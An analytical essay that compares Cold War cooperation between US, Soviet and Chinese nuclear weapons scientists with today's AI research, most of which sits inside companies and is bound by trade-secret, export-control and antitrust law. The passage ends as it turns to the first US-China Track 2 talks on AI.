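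That month Velikhov told reporters that the Soviet authorities had agreed to let their scientists cooperate with the Americans independently, according to Papers Past's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. The party's records suggest otherwise. In *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), also dated July 9, the CPSU Central Committee put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and ordered the academy to form a team with members from other departments. It also told its propaganda department to arrange a newspaper interview with Velikhov and a television report from one of the stations.

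The project was private on the American side, and Soviet scientists were to put their instruments on land in Nevada that the government did not own. One American seismologist had "a strong suspicion" that the Soviets had more than scientific reasons for the project, but thought the experiments could still be valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*. The party resolution suggests that the suspicion was roughly correct.

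The experiments bore on a serious accusation. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly said that the Soviet Union had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Seismologists estimated the size of Soviet tests from outside the country by measuring P waves, the first seismic waves to arrive. They averaged the readings from many stations into a magnitude, M, and then worked out the yield in kilotons, q, from a formula:

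M = A + B log q + a correction for the test site

The constants A and B came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Both places have unusually hot rock deep underground, which weakens the waves. Kazakhstan does not, so a Soviet bomb there produced a stronger signal than an American bomb of the same size in Nevada. The Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska in 1965 at 300 kilotons.

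The Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted in 1977 that Soviet readings needed a correction. To be sure they didn't underestimate any Soviet test, they recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) attribute the accusations of cheating to this choice. Neither was a neutral observer, since Christopher Paine worked for the NRDC and Gregory van der Vink worked for IRIS, a university consortium that later installed seismic stations across the Soviet Union. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found no technical basis for the accusations.

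Stations inside the country could improve the estimates because they also recorded waves that fade over long distances. The usual method had an uncertainty factor of 2, which meant that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If several independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, combining Z of them reduces it to

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

With K = 2, combining two methods gives a factor of about 1.6, and combining three gives 1.5. Combining methods reduces only the random errors. Removing the error caused by local rock requires recording an explosion of known yield, and only the two governments had the yield figures.

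The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987, so the American field team at first had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record. Its leader, Jonathan Berger, was nevertheless very pleased with the data, he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union*. In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists fired three large chemical explosions to test how sensitive the stations were and how well high-frequency waves traveled through the rock. Afterwards, according to Physics Today, the Soviets showed interest in keeping the three stations and adding five more at distances of over 1,000 kilometers.

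The White House was less enthusiastic. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey put 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, yet complained that seismologists had no hard data from there. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that such stations would serve no practical purpose, and also that there was too little data to support the claims made for seismology. The environmental group had shown that the Soviet Union would accept foreign instruments near its test site, but it could not get its own government interested in the results.

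### Two explosions in 1988

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests with the cable method, which it called CORRTEX. At the Washington summit of December 1987 the two governments agreed to design a joint experiment, and their foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow the following May. In June the governments exchanged technical data on past tests, including the yields of five Soviet explosions. The 1974 treaty had provided for such an exchange only after ratification.

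On August 17, 1988, several dozen Soviet specialists were at the Nevada Test Site for the first explosion, called Kearsarge. The Americans had lowered their cable into a second hole about ten meters from the one that held the bomb, and instruments recorded how fast the shock wave shortened the cable. The Soviet team made its own measurements. On September 14 the two teams repeated the exercise at Semipalatinsk with a Soviet bomb.

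CORRTEX was supposed to be the more accurate method, and the administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3. The claim depended on knowing the rock and the position of the bomb very well. For a test near the limit at a depth of 700 meters, a one-meter error in the distance between bomb and cable would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depended on the analyst's judgment. For an American test in granite with a known yield of 62 kilotons, estimates ranged from 45 to 175 kilotons over one stretch of the cable data, but from 45 to 75 over a shorter stretch that analysts chose from experience with similar tests.

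The result in Nevada was awkward for the American side. According to press reports, CORRTEX measured the explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140, the planned yield. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that American equipment had recorded a US violation. The chief US negotiator, Paul Robinson, said that the yield was clearly below the limit. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the CORRTEX reading was within the method's stated margin of error, so the method had not failed. One explosion could not show that seismology was better, but it made it harder to defend the idea that only cable measurements could be trusted.

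On the day of the second explosion, the White House still declared that the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

The experiment helped produce a treaty that both countries could ratify. Negotiators wrote a new protocol with extremely detailed rules for on-site measurement. In *Verification of the Threshold Test Ban*, the physicist Panofsky judges that it met the standard for adequate verification, but warns that carrying it out would cost a significant fraction of what the tests themselves cost. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and ratification followed on December 11, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017).

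It is more doubtful that this was the best use of the scientists' effort. A CORRTEX cable must be buried beside the bomb before the explosion, so it cannot detect secret tests, as monitoring a complete test ban would require. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior nuclear post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this limitation as an advantage, because the longer everyone worked on irrelevant methods, the easier it would be to resist a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine see a conflict of interest, because the institutions that judged whether a treaty was verifiable also opposed further limits on testing. They suspect that Soviet weapons scientists liked the cable for the same reason, though they call this speculation.

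None of this means that the weapons scientists on either side were dishonest in their measurements. They answered the question they were given, and their employers had an interest in the choice of question.

The participants tended to value the personal contact more than the measurements. Mikhailov thought the main result was the chance to get to know the American nuclear physicists, and Avrorin recalled an American at Semipalatinsk who said he could no longer imagine the two countries starting a war, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

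### The laboratories after the Soviet collapse

On February 23, 1992, less than two months after the Soviet Union dissolved, Los Alamos director Siegfried Hecker landed at Arzamas-16 (now Sarov) with two senior scientists from his laboratory and three colleagues from Livermore (Hecker 2017). A photograph in Los Alamos Science shows the Russians who met them at the airport, including Alexander Pavlovskii, who had been unable to tell Fowler where he worked.

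The Russian laboratories were desperately short of money, and the US government worried about the security of their weapons, materials and experts. The two sides started with basic science and gradually moved to more sensitive subjects. Their governments made a separate agreement for work on the warheads themselves. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2023) covers that agreement.

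The program lasted about two decades and was far larger than any before it. Scientists made hundreds of visits to each other's laboratories and advised their governments on where cooperation would be most productive, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023). The Carnegie Corporation of New York counts more than 25 joint experimental campaigns and over 400 papers.

The disasters that Western governments had feared did not happen. Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, reports no serious nuclear accidents, no stolen weapons and only minimal losses of nuclear material. It is hard to know how much the program contributed to this outcome, since Russia had its own reasons to guard its bombs and the United States was also paying for other security work there. Hecker is also judging a program that he helped to found. Still, the laboratories were working on the right problem, and few other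 Americans would have had the knowledge to help or the standing to be admitted to Russian nuclear sites.

### A Chinese version, with more supervision

Contact with China's weapons scientists began in January 1979, at a banquet in Washington for a Chinese delegation. A physicist whom Harold Agnew, then the director of Los Alamos, knew as K. C. Wang asked about his interests, and Agnew answered "defense science." Agnew did not know that the physicist was Wang Ganchang, who had led the experimental work on China's first atomic bomb. This account comes from Hecker (2026), *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*.

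An invitation to China then came from Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who had close ties to the weapons program. By the time Agnew reached China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982, he was running a private company, General Atomics, and he said he came as a private citizen. He walked through the test tunnels, picked up pieces of rock and gave them to Los Alamos to analyze. Information that Americans gathered on such visits later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

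Agnew's hosts wanted help with permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States had discussed with the Soviet Union. As a private citizen, Agnew could take the request to Washington but could not grant it. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very shortsighted.

Both sides wanted information as well as friendship. Three of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990 had links to intelligence analysis. Hecker thinks the Chinese mostly wanted to learn how American laboratories trained people and organized research, which would stay useful much longer than any particular secret.

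In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues proposed a regular program like the one with Russia. Yang advised Hecker to come either as a scientist, so that the weapons academy could deal with him directly, or as an official, who would have to go through the military's science commission in Beijing, with "no mixing" of the two. That July, according to Prindle's *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), the State Department asked the Department of Energy to set up scientific contacts.

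Hecker visited the weapons academy in October. Its scientists were candid about many things, but nobody told the Americans about the nuclear test that China carried out on October 7, while the academy's director was entertaining them.

Washington controlled the program much more closely than the one with Russia. Six agencies supervised it, including the State Department and the National Security Council, and the State Department limited the early work to nonproliferation and to safeguards, which keep track of nuclear material. Officials worried about Chinese spying and about China's possible links to weapons programs in Pakistan and North Korea. As a result, the Americans lost much of their contact with the Chinese bomb designers and worked more with a civilian institute. In June 1998 they spent a week there showing Chinese officials how to combine alarms, measuring instruments and record-keeping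 into one system for protecting nuclear material.

### The Cox Report

The investigation that ended the program began in 1998, when the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to find out whether two private American companies, Loral and Hughes, had given China missile technology while using Chinese rockets to launch satellites. Loral later settled for $14 million, and the government fined Hughes $32 million.

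In October 1998 the committee extended its investigation to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a modern American submarine warhead. On May 25, 1999, the committee publicly reported that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

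There was real espionage behind the accusations. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained secret warhead information by spying, and that this had probably sped up its later work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also advised the government to weigh the value of contacts between laboratories before giving them up. A Stanford University group that included Panofsky was harsher about the committee's work, finding errors of fact and unwarranted conclusions (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, *The Cox Committee Report*, 1999).

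The more specific charge was that American and Chinese weapons scientists had met without proper controls. Marco Di Capua of Livermore replied in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* that elaborate controls had been in place from the beginning. He was defending his own laboratory's work, but the six supervising agencies and Hecker's frustration with them are good evidence for his claim. China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories, and the US government and Congress strongly discouraged reviving it.

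### What state employment could not supply

The technical side of these projects was much easier because the weapons scientists worked for the state. They already had security clearances, so their governments could brief them on what to protect. They belonged to a chain of command, and once the ministers had signed in 1988, the laboratories prepared the explosions. Each government alone owned its test data, so it could hand over the yields of old explosions without asking a company for permission.

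A sole owner of data can also refuse to release it. The US government would not publish the Soviet yields it had received in 1988, although a Soviet deputy foreign minister said that his side had no objection, according to Cochran's sworn testimony. Independent seismologists wanted the figures to test their methods. The NRDC and a lawyers' group sued for them. The Department of Energy argued that Cochran's evidence was hearsay and that the department could not reveal what it knew about the Soviet position. A court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved. Private seismologists could publish and criticize their government, but they lacked some of the best data.

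A clearance did not protect scientists from suspicion either. Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, became the main suspect in the W88 investigation. The Justice Department indicted him in December 1999 for mishandling nuclear weapons information, but not for espionage, according to the Congressional Research Service (2000). He spent nine months in jail without bail, much of it in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one charge, and the judge apologized to him. Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious but says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

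The Chinese scientists suffered too. Many people in China, apparently including some of the weapons pioneers' relatives and friends, believed the American claim that the pioneers had relied on stolen designs. When Hecker tried to restart the program in 2004, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, wanted a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, could get officials to agree that it had been legal but not that it had been beneficial, and he told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it.

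The weapons laboratories never resumed the program. Hecker left Los Alamos for Stanford in 2005, and as a professor he was able to hold workshops with many of the same Chinese specialists for most of the next two decades.

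## From 2012: AI expertise moves into companies, and secrecy with it

At the start of the 2010s, universities did much of the leading AI research and published nearly all of it, while state weapons scientists worked in secret. In 2012 three people at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition program that persuaded much of the field to take large neural networks seriously, and described it in a publicly available paper. The next year Google bought their small company and hired all three.

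Many of their colleagues later made the same move. Brookings attributes the dominance of a few companies to their better access to data, computing power and skilled people. By the time governments wanted to discuss AI with their rivals, most of the people who could build the best systems worked for private companies, which had mostly stopped publishing how they built them.

### Who employs the experts

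Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Universities produced one on their own and five with companies. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Anthropic 7.

The research group Epoch AI selects the notable models by hand, for reasons such as record performance, historical importance or a large number of citations. The 91.6% is therefore a share of prominent models, not of experts. A university group that finds a serious flaw in a company's model adds nothing to the academic count, although its members may be the right people to send to a meeting about safety.

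Figures on new doctorates come closer to measuring expertise. The standard historical source is Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), *The growing influence of industry in AI research*. Almost 70% of new AI PhDs went to work for companies in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, according to a Financial Times summary of that study in beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*. Companies also hired established academics at eight times the 2006 rate. Nur Ahmed said many researchers had given up lines of work because they lacked the computing power and engineers to compete.

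The share of new AI PhDs going into industry has since stopped rising. According to the education chapter of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024 and 31.59% into academia. The number of new PhDs grew by 22% in two years, and all of the growth went to academia.

Government's share of new graduates stayed below 5% in every year from 2010 to 2024. This may be the most important of these figures for diplomacy, because a government that wants its own AI experts has to find them in that small group or borrow them from elsewhere. The figures cover only people with doctorates, though, and "industry" includes many firms that train no frontier models.

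Money explains much of the movement of AI expertise into companies. In 2021, US agencies other than the Defense Department gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research, the same amount Google had spent on its DeepMind laboratory in 2019, according to Eastwood's *Study*, an MIT summary of work by Ahmed and colleagues. AI companies now spend far more. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The company plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing power, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

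These sums include the computers that answer customers' questions, so none of them is the cost of training one model. Companies seldom publish training costs, and the figures they do publish can leave out a lot. In 2024 DeepSeek put the cost of its V3 model at about $5.6 million, but that covered only the rental value of the chips during the final training run, not salaries or earlier experiments.

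Whoever funds research usually owns the results, as the US government did when it paid contractors to develop weapons. Investors and customers fund frontier AI models, so the companies that build them own the knowledge.

### Chinese companies and state-backed laboratories

China produced 30 notable models in 2025, compared with America's 50, and most of the leading Chinese developers were also companies. Stanford HAI counted 11 models from the e-commerce group Alibaba, 4 from DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and 3 from the start-up Moonshot. Tsinghua University in Beijing had 4, but at least three of those must have involved partners outside academia, because universities worldwide produced only one notable model without such partners.

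China also has state-backed laboratories that work on large models. The Beijing Academy of AI opened in 2018 with support from the city and the science ministry, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory followed in 2020, backed by its own city. Such laboratories were near the front of the field for a while. In 2021 the Beijing academy presented Wu Dao 2.0, then one of the largest models in the world. But neither laboratory is among the 20 organizations with the most notable models in 2025 on Epoch's list. The bottom five had one model each, so neither laboratory can have had more than one. Epoch's selection may miss some Chinese work, but it is unlikely to have missed a rival to DeepSeek.

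An American who meets a scientist from the Shanghai laboratory is therefore probably not meeting someone who trains China's best models. The scientist may know a great deal about testing, and Beijing may find it easier to send a state-backed researcher abroad than a company's engineer. But that researcher cannot describe DeepSeek's methods firsthand or make promises for the company. The Chinese government could presumably pressure DeepSeek, but its officials might not know what to ask for. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the government does not yet have an agency with clear power to evaluate frontier models.

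### The end of open publication

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that encouraged its researchers to publish. In 2019 it held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for several months because it feared misuse. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 still gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the mix of text used to train it.

In March 2023, OpenAI broke with earlier publishing practice in its technical report on GPT-4. It published many test results and a long discussion of risks, but withheld the model's size, its hardware, the amount of computation, the training data and the training method. The company cited competition, as a firm protecting a trade secret would, and safety, which is closer to a government's reason for classifying a weapon design. Outsiders could not tell which had mattered more.

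The leading developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training time for several of their largest systems. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, developers released 80 without their training code and made that code fully open for only 4. Stanford HAI found that the two groups were about equal in size as recently as 2020.

A broader measure shows a similar decline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they tell the public. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Some of the fall comes from changes to the index. The team made several indicators stricter and added four companies, two of which tied for the lowest score, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

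But stricter scoring does not account for all of it. Only 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to report on themselves, down from 74% the year before. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs published how much computation and energy it used in training, but it did not do so in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

Developers report many evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but with too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. This gap is serious because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. A company researcher in talks can point to a long public list of tests, but the other side cannot check them the way Soviet and American teams checked each other's explosions in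 1988.

Open-weight models are a partial exception to this secrecy. Weights are the values of a model's parameters after training, and anyone who downloads them can run, modify and test the model without asking the developer. An American laboratory can therefore measure how much a DeepSeek model would help a hacker. This is closer to the Cold War practice of bringing one's own instruments than anything possible with a closed model, though it reveals nothing about the developer's unreleased models.

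Weights also do not show how the developer made the model. DeepSeek, which scored 32 on the transparency index, has published fairly detailed papers on its training techniques but not its training data. Alibaba has been less forthcoming and scored 26. IBM and the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, are much more open, though neither builds the models that worry governments most. IBM scored 95, and the Allen Institute releases the data and code behind its Olmo models as well as the weights.

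### Trade secrets and contracts

A company researcher who attends talks is bound by several bodies of law, the most basic of which is trade secret law. US federal law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't easily discover it by proper means.

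Disclosure can destroy both conditions at once. The Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who reveals a trade secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right. Government secrets can keep their legal protection after a leak. A bomb design that leaked to a newspaper remained Restricted Data, and officials could still prosecute people who passed it on. A company that accidentally reveals a training method at a conference can't regain trade-secret protection, so its lawyers have good reason to review slides in advance.

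The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime, including by employees who have lawful access to a secret and pass it on without authorization. The ordinary offense carries up to ten years in prison. If the person intends or knows that the disclosure will benefit a foreign government or an institution it controls or sponsors, the maximum is fifteen years and a fine of $5 million. A Chinese university or state-backed laboratory could well count as such an institution.

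These penalties apply only to trade secrets, and only when the employee lacks the employer's permission. A researcher who explains well-known methods to a Chinese professor commits no crime. The act gives the employer roughly the power that the Atomic Energy Commission had over a weapons scientist, but does not require the employer to consider the national interest.

Employment contracts usually cover all confidential information, whether or not it qualifies as a trade secret, and the duty to keep it secret continues after the employee leaves. California, where several frontier companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, but it does enforce promises of confidentiality. Federal law protects employees who confidentially report a suspected crime to a lawyer or an American official, but not those who tell a foreign expert about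 a danger, even one that threatens both countries.

### Export controls on a conversation

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations govern the goods and technical knowledge that Americans may send abroad. Even a spoken explanation can count as a "release" of technology. An American who explains controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in Shanghai is exporting it, and the same conversation in San Francisco is a "deemed export," which the law treats as an export to the engineer's home country. The deemed export rule does not cover sharing technology with U.S. citizens or lawful permanent residents.

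Export controls do not cover published information or most results of research that a university intends to publish. As companies have published less, more of their methods have remained within reach of these controls. Researchers could have discussed those methods with anybody if their companies had published them.

Whether an unpublished method needs a license depends on what it is and who receives it. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Much unpublished AI knowledge is not on the list, so companies can often share it without a license. However, in early 2025 the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of AI and the model developer Z.ai on its Entity List, so sharing even unlisted technology with them requires a license.

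The position can change quickly. On June 12, 2026, the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The models had not been under any export control before, and the order covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States, as Just Security, a legal affairs journal, pointed out. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers.

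Nobody had used export law in this way before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). The dispute is over whether letting people use a model releases its technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating use as a release is a considerable stretch. A user gets answers to prompts but never sees the weights or the source code. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

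The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of this. But existing rules don't count the compiled form of a program as a deemed export, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make the compiled program a release, it's hard to see why distillation should make every chat with a model a release. A customer sued over the order on June 23.

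By November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a newer public version, Fable 5.2, so the order did not keep the product line off the market for long. The precedent still matters for talks because, while the order applied, an Anthropic researcher at a meeting could not lawfully have let a Chinese or British colleague type a question into Fable 5 without a license. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that the deemed-export rule could extend to their own foreign employees and contractors, including those who accessed the model only through an internal tool.

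Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, said such letters need no formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, according to S&P Global. American diplomats could therefore invite a company to demonstrate a model to a foreign delegation without knowing that another department had recently made the demonstration illegal.

### Competition law

US antitrust law creates a further difficulty for researchers from competing companies if the talks turn to limits on AI development. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn an agreement to restrict output without asking whether the firms had good reasons, and a promise between OpenAI and Anthropic to train no model above a certain size could look a lot like such an agreement.

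Saying that the limit is for safety may not help. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. A temporary pause on a dangerous kind of training is much easier to defend than a ban on price competition, and a court might treat it differently, but few company lawyers would want to test that in court.

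Under antitrust law, competitors may jointly ask the US government to impose a limit on all of them, and they may obey one that Congress enacts. They can usually develop common safety tests too, because courts weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition. They risk breaking the law if they reach a private understanding, which a court can infer from their conduct even without a signed document. If a Chinese delegate asks two American researchers whether their companies would both stop at a certain threshold, it is safest for each to say nothing about the other's plans.

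Weapons scientists never had this antitrust problem. Los Alamos and Livermore competed fiercely over bomb designs, but they both stopped testing in 1958 on Eisenhower's orders, so nobody could accuse them of running a cartel.

### What binds the Chinese side

Chinese law has close equivalents of most of these rules. Its definition of a trade secret also requires commercial value, secrecy and protective measures by the owner. Since 2021, supplying trade secrets to foreign organizations or individuals has been a separate offense under the criminal code. The Anti-Monopoly Law is more explicit than its American counterpart because it specifically forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products, though it allows exemptions for some public-interest purposes.

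China also controls technology exports. In 2020 it added several AI techniques, including the personalized recommendation methods behind apps such as TikTok, to its list of technologies that companies need a license to export.

The larger difference is that state secrecy can reach into private companies more easily in China. The State Secrets Law covers scientific and technological matters, and the 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law extended that law to documents and data that concern "national security and interests" even if they are not state secrets. These terms are broad, and the authorities decide what they cover. An American researcher with a good lawyer can usually work out beforehand which answers are safe. A DeepSeek engineer probably can't be as sure, and so has more reason to stay at home or to repeat what the company has already published.

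### One question about a dangerous capability

Suppose a Chinese scientist at an unofficial meeting asks a researcher from an American company, "How do you test whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack?" A good answer might make both countries safer. The researcher could draw on three kinds of information.

| Kind of information | Examples | Who can release it |
|---|---|---|
| Published | The company's risk policy; scores on public tests; a general account of letting a model attack a simulated network | Already public |
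| Releasable by the employer | The company's private test tasks; results for unreleased models; how often its safeguards fail | The company, if no export license is necessary |
| Barred by law | Classified government test tasks, thresholds and results | Only the government |

The researcher can have a decent conversation using only published information. They can explain that testers put the model on an isolated network, give it hacking tools, and record how many steps of an attack it completes without human help. They can also explain why a low score proves little if the testers did not try hard to get the model's best performance. Export law does not restrict any of this, although the employer may still want to approve the researcher's appearance.

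The scientist will probably then ask which tasks the model failed, how much its score changed when the testers gave it more time, and what result would make the company delay a release. The employer decides which of these details can be shared. Anthropic, for example, recently gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, extensive internal data on how far AI was speeding up its research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

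No statute required those cuts. Anthropic also had public and private versions of its August 2026 risk report, and it showed METR the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A reader with only the public version would have trouble judging that disagreement, and a Chinese scientist listening to a company researcher is in the same position.

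A confidentiality agreement can sometimes let a company's researchers discuss its secrets with outsiders, because the company keeps its legal protection for secrets shared this way. This works with an American nonprofit, but it is much less attractive with a professor in Beijing, against whom the company would struggle to enforce the agreement.

Companies cannot authorize their researchers to answer questions about information the government keeps secret. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary, classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of companies' advanced models. The tests are secret because the thresholds could reveal what American agencies can do in attack and defense, according to Asia Society. The bar on answering questions about nuclear weapons is older. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the US weapons laboratories, has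 tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. A test question that contained real weapons data would be Restricted Data, even if a company owned the model being tested. Most company researchers have no clearance and would not know the answer anyway.

### Who can afford to disclose first

In 1988 the US government could decide on its own to share its nuclear test yields with the Soviet Union. To give China a comparable account of how the United States tests frontier AI, it would need information from several companies. Each company controls only its own information and would prefer that the others disclose theirs first.

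Suppose, for example, that publishing a good safety test would save each of five American companies $30 million in accidents and duplicated work, but would cost the company that published it $100 million because competitors could see how its models work. A government that owned all five laboratories would publish the test, because the total benefit would be $150 million and the cost at most $100 million. The government's cost might be lower, since some of what the publishing company lost would go to the other four. A company deciding for itself would not publish, because it would save only $30 million at a cost of $100 million.

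The calculation would change if the main beneficiary were a Chinese competitor, and then a government might also refuse. State ownership didn't guarantee openness in the Cold War either, as the NRDC found when it sued to obtain the Soviet test yields. But the state could decide for all its laboratories at once. Legislation can partly restore that ability by making every company disclose the same things, and the European Union and California have passed transparency rules for large AI models.

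There is a good argument that company secrecy is less of a problem than this suggests. Most knowledge about AI safety was never secret by law, so a company that wants to publish a way of testing models can usually do so without asking a government to declassify anything, and companies often have. Publishing may even benefit the company, because common tests make its own claims more credible and might help prevent an accident at a careless competitor, which could lead to regulation of every company.

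Nuclear safeguards are the best example of safety work that AI companies share. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration together developed classifiers, programs that detect when a conversation with a model is heading toward nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society, they are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic has little reason to withhold it, since competitors would not win customers from Anthropic by using it.

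The argument is right about methods like this one, which would be useful subjects for US–China talks. It is weaker for information that would help a rival judge how dangerous a particular model is, because the same information reveals how capable the model is and sometimes how the company built it. The classifier is also a poor example of companies managing without the state, because a government agency supplied the weapons knowledge and had to agree to share the result. The Forum members that Wan and colleagues scored were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all American, so a method shared only among them has not yet reached anyone in China.

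## From 2019: who attended the first US–China talks on AI

Most people in the early Track 2 talks on AI came from foreign policy or the military, as Xu and Sun observed in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (2024). Frontier companies began sending staff in 2023, though only a few, and no large Chinese developer took part in the best-known company meetings.

### Scholars and retired officers

The Brookings Institution, a policy institute in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019 that was still running in 2026. Two American participants, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, discussed it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast they recorded at a United Nations conference. Hass, who runs the Brookings China center, and Edelman, who directs a project on technology and national security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,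 are both former US officials. Edelman had just appeared on stage with a Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua. None of the three works for an AI company.

Edelman argues for the dialogue on the grounds that officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study of every problem, so outsiders can work out ideas that governments are free to adopt or disown. This argument does not depend on inside knowledge of AI models. The work suits people who know how a proposal gets through a ministry or the White House, but they are less useful for determining what a particular model can do.

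A Track 2 series on military AI, which met in Thailand in May 2024, relied on people with even closer ties to government. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* names one participant, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. A former senior US official described the talks anonymously. The American team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards.

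In one exercise, the participants imagined that a fault in an algorithm had caused one country's weapon to hit the other's aircraft and kill the pilot. They soon realized that nobody would believe this explanation unless the first country had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness. The group then discussed how to test military AI and investigate accidents. During talks about acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant, whom the American called an official, proposed a 75% safety level and asked whether the remaining risk meant "one dead American." The American thought this might have been a joke.

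For these subjects the absence of company researchers probably mattered little, since a former head of the Pentagon's AI center knows how armed forces test and use such systems. But the group's next theme was generative AI and chemical and biological weapons, and AI companies hold much of the best evidence about what information someone planning an attack could get from their chatbots.

One participant told DefenseScoop that without Track 2 talks, AI would probably not have been among the results of President Biden's summit with Xi Jinping in November 2023. This is plausible, because officials need to be comfortable with a subject before they recommend it to a president. But people who spend weeks on Track 2 talks may be inclined to believe the talks made a difference.

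### Companies in Geneva, academics opposite

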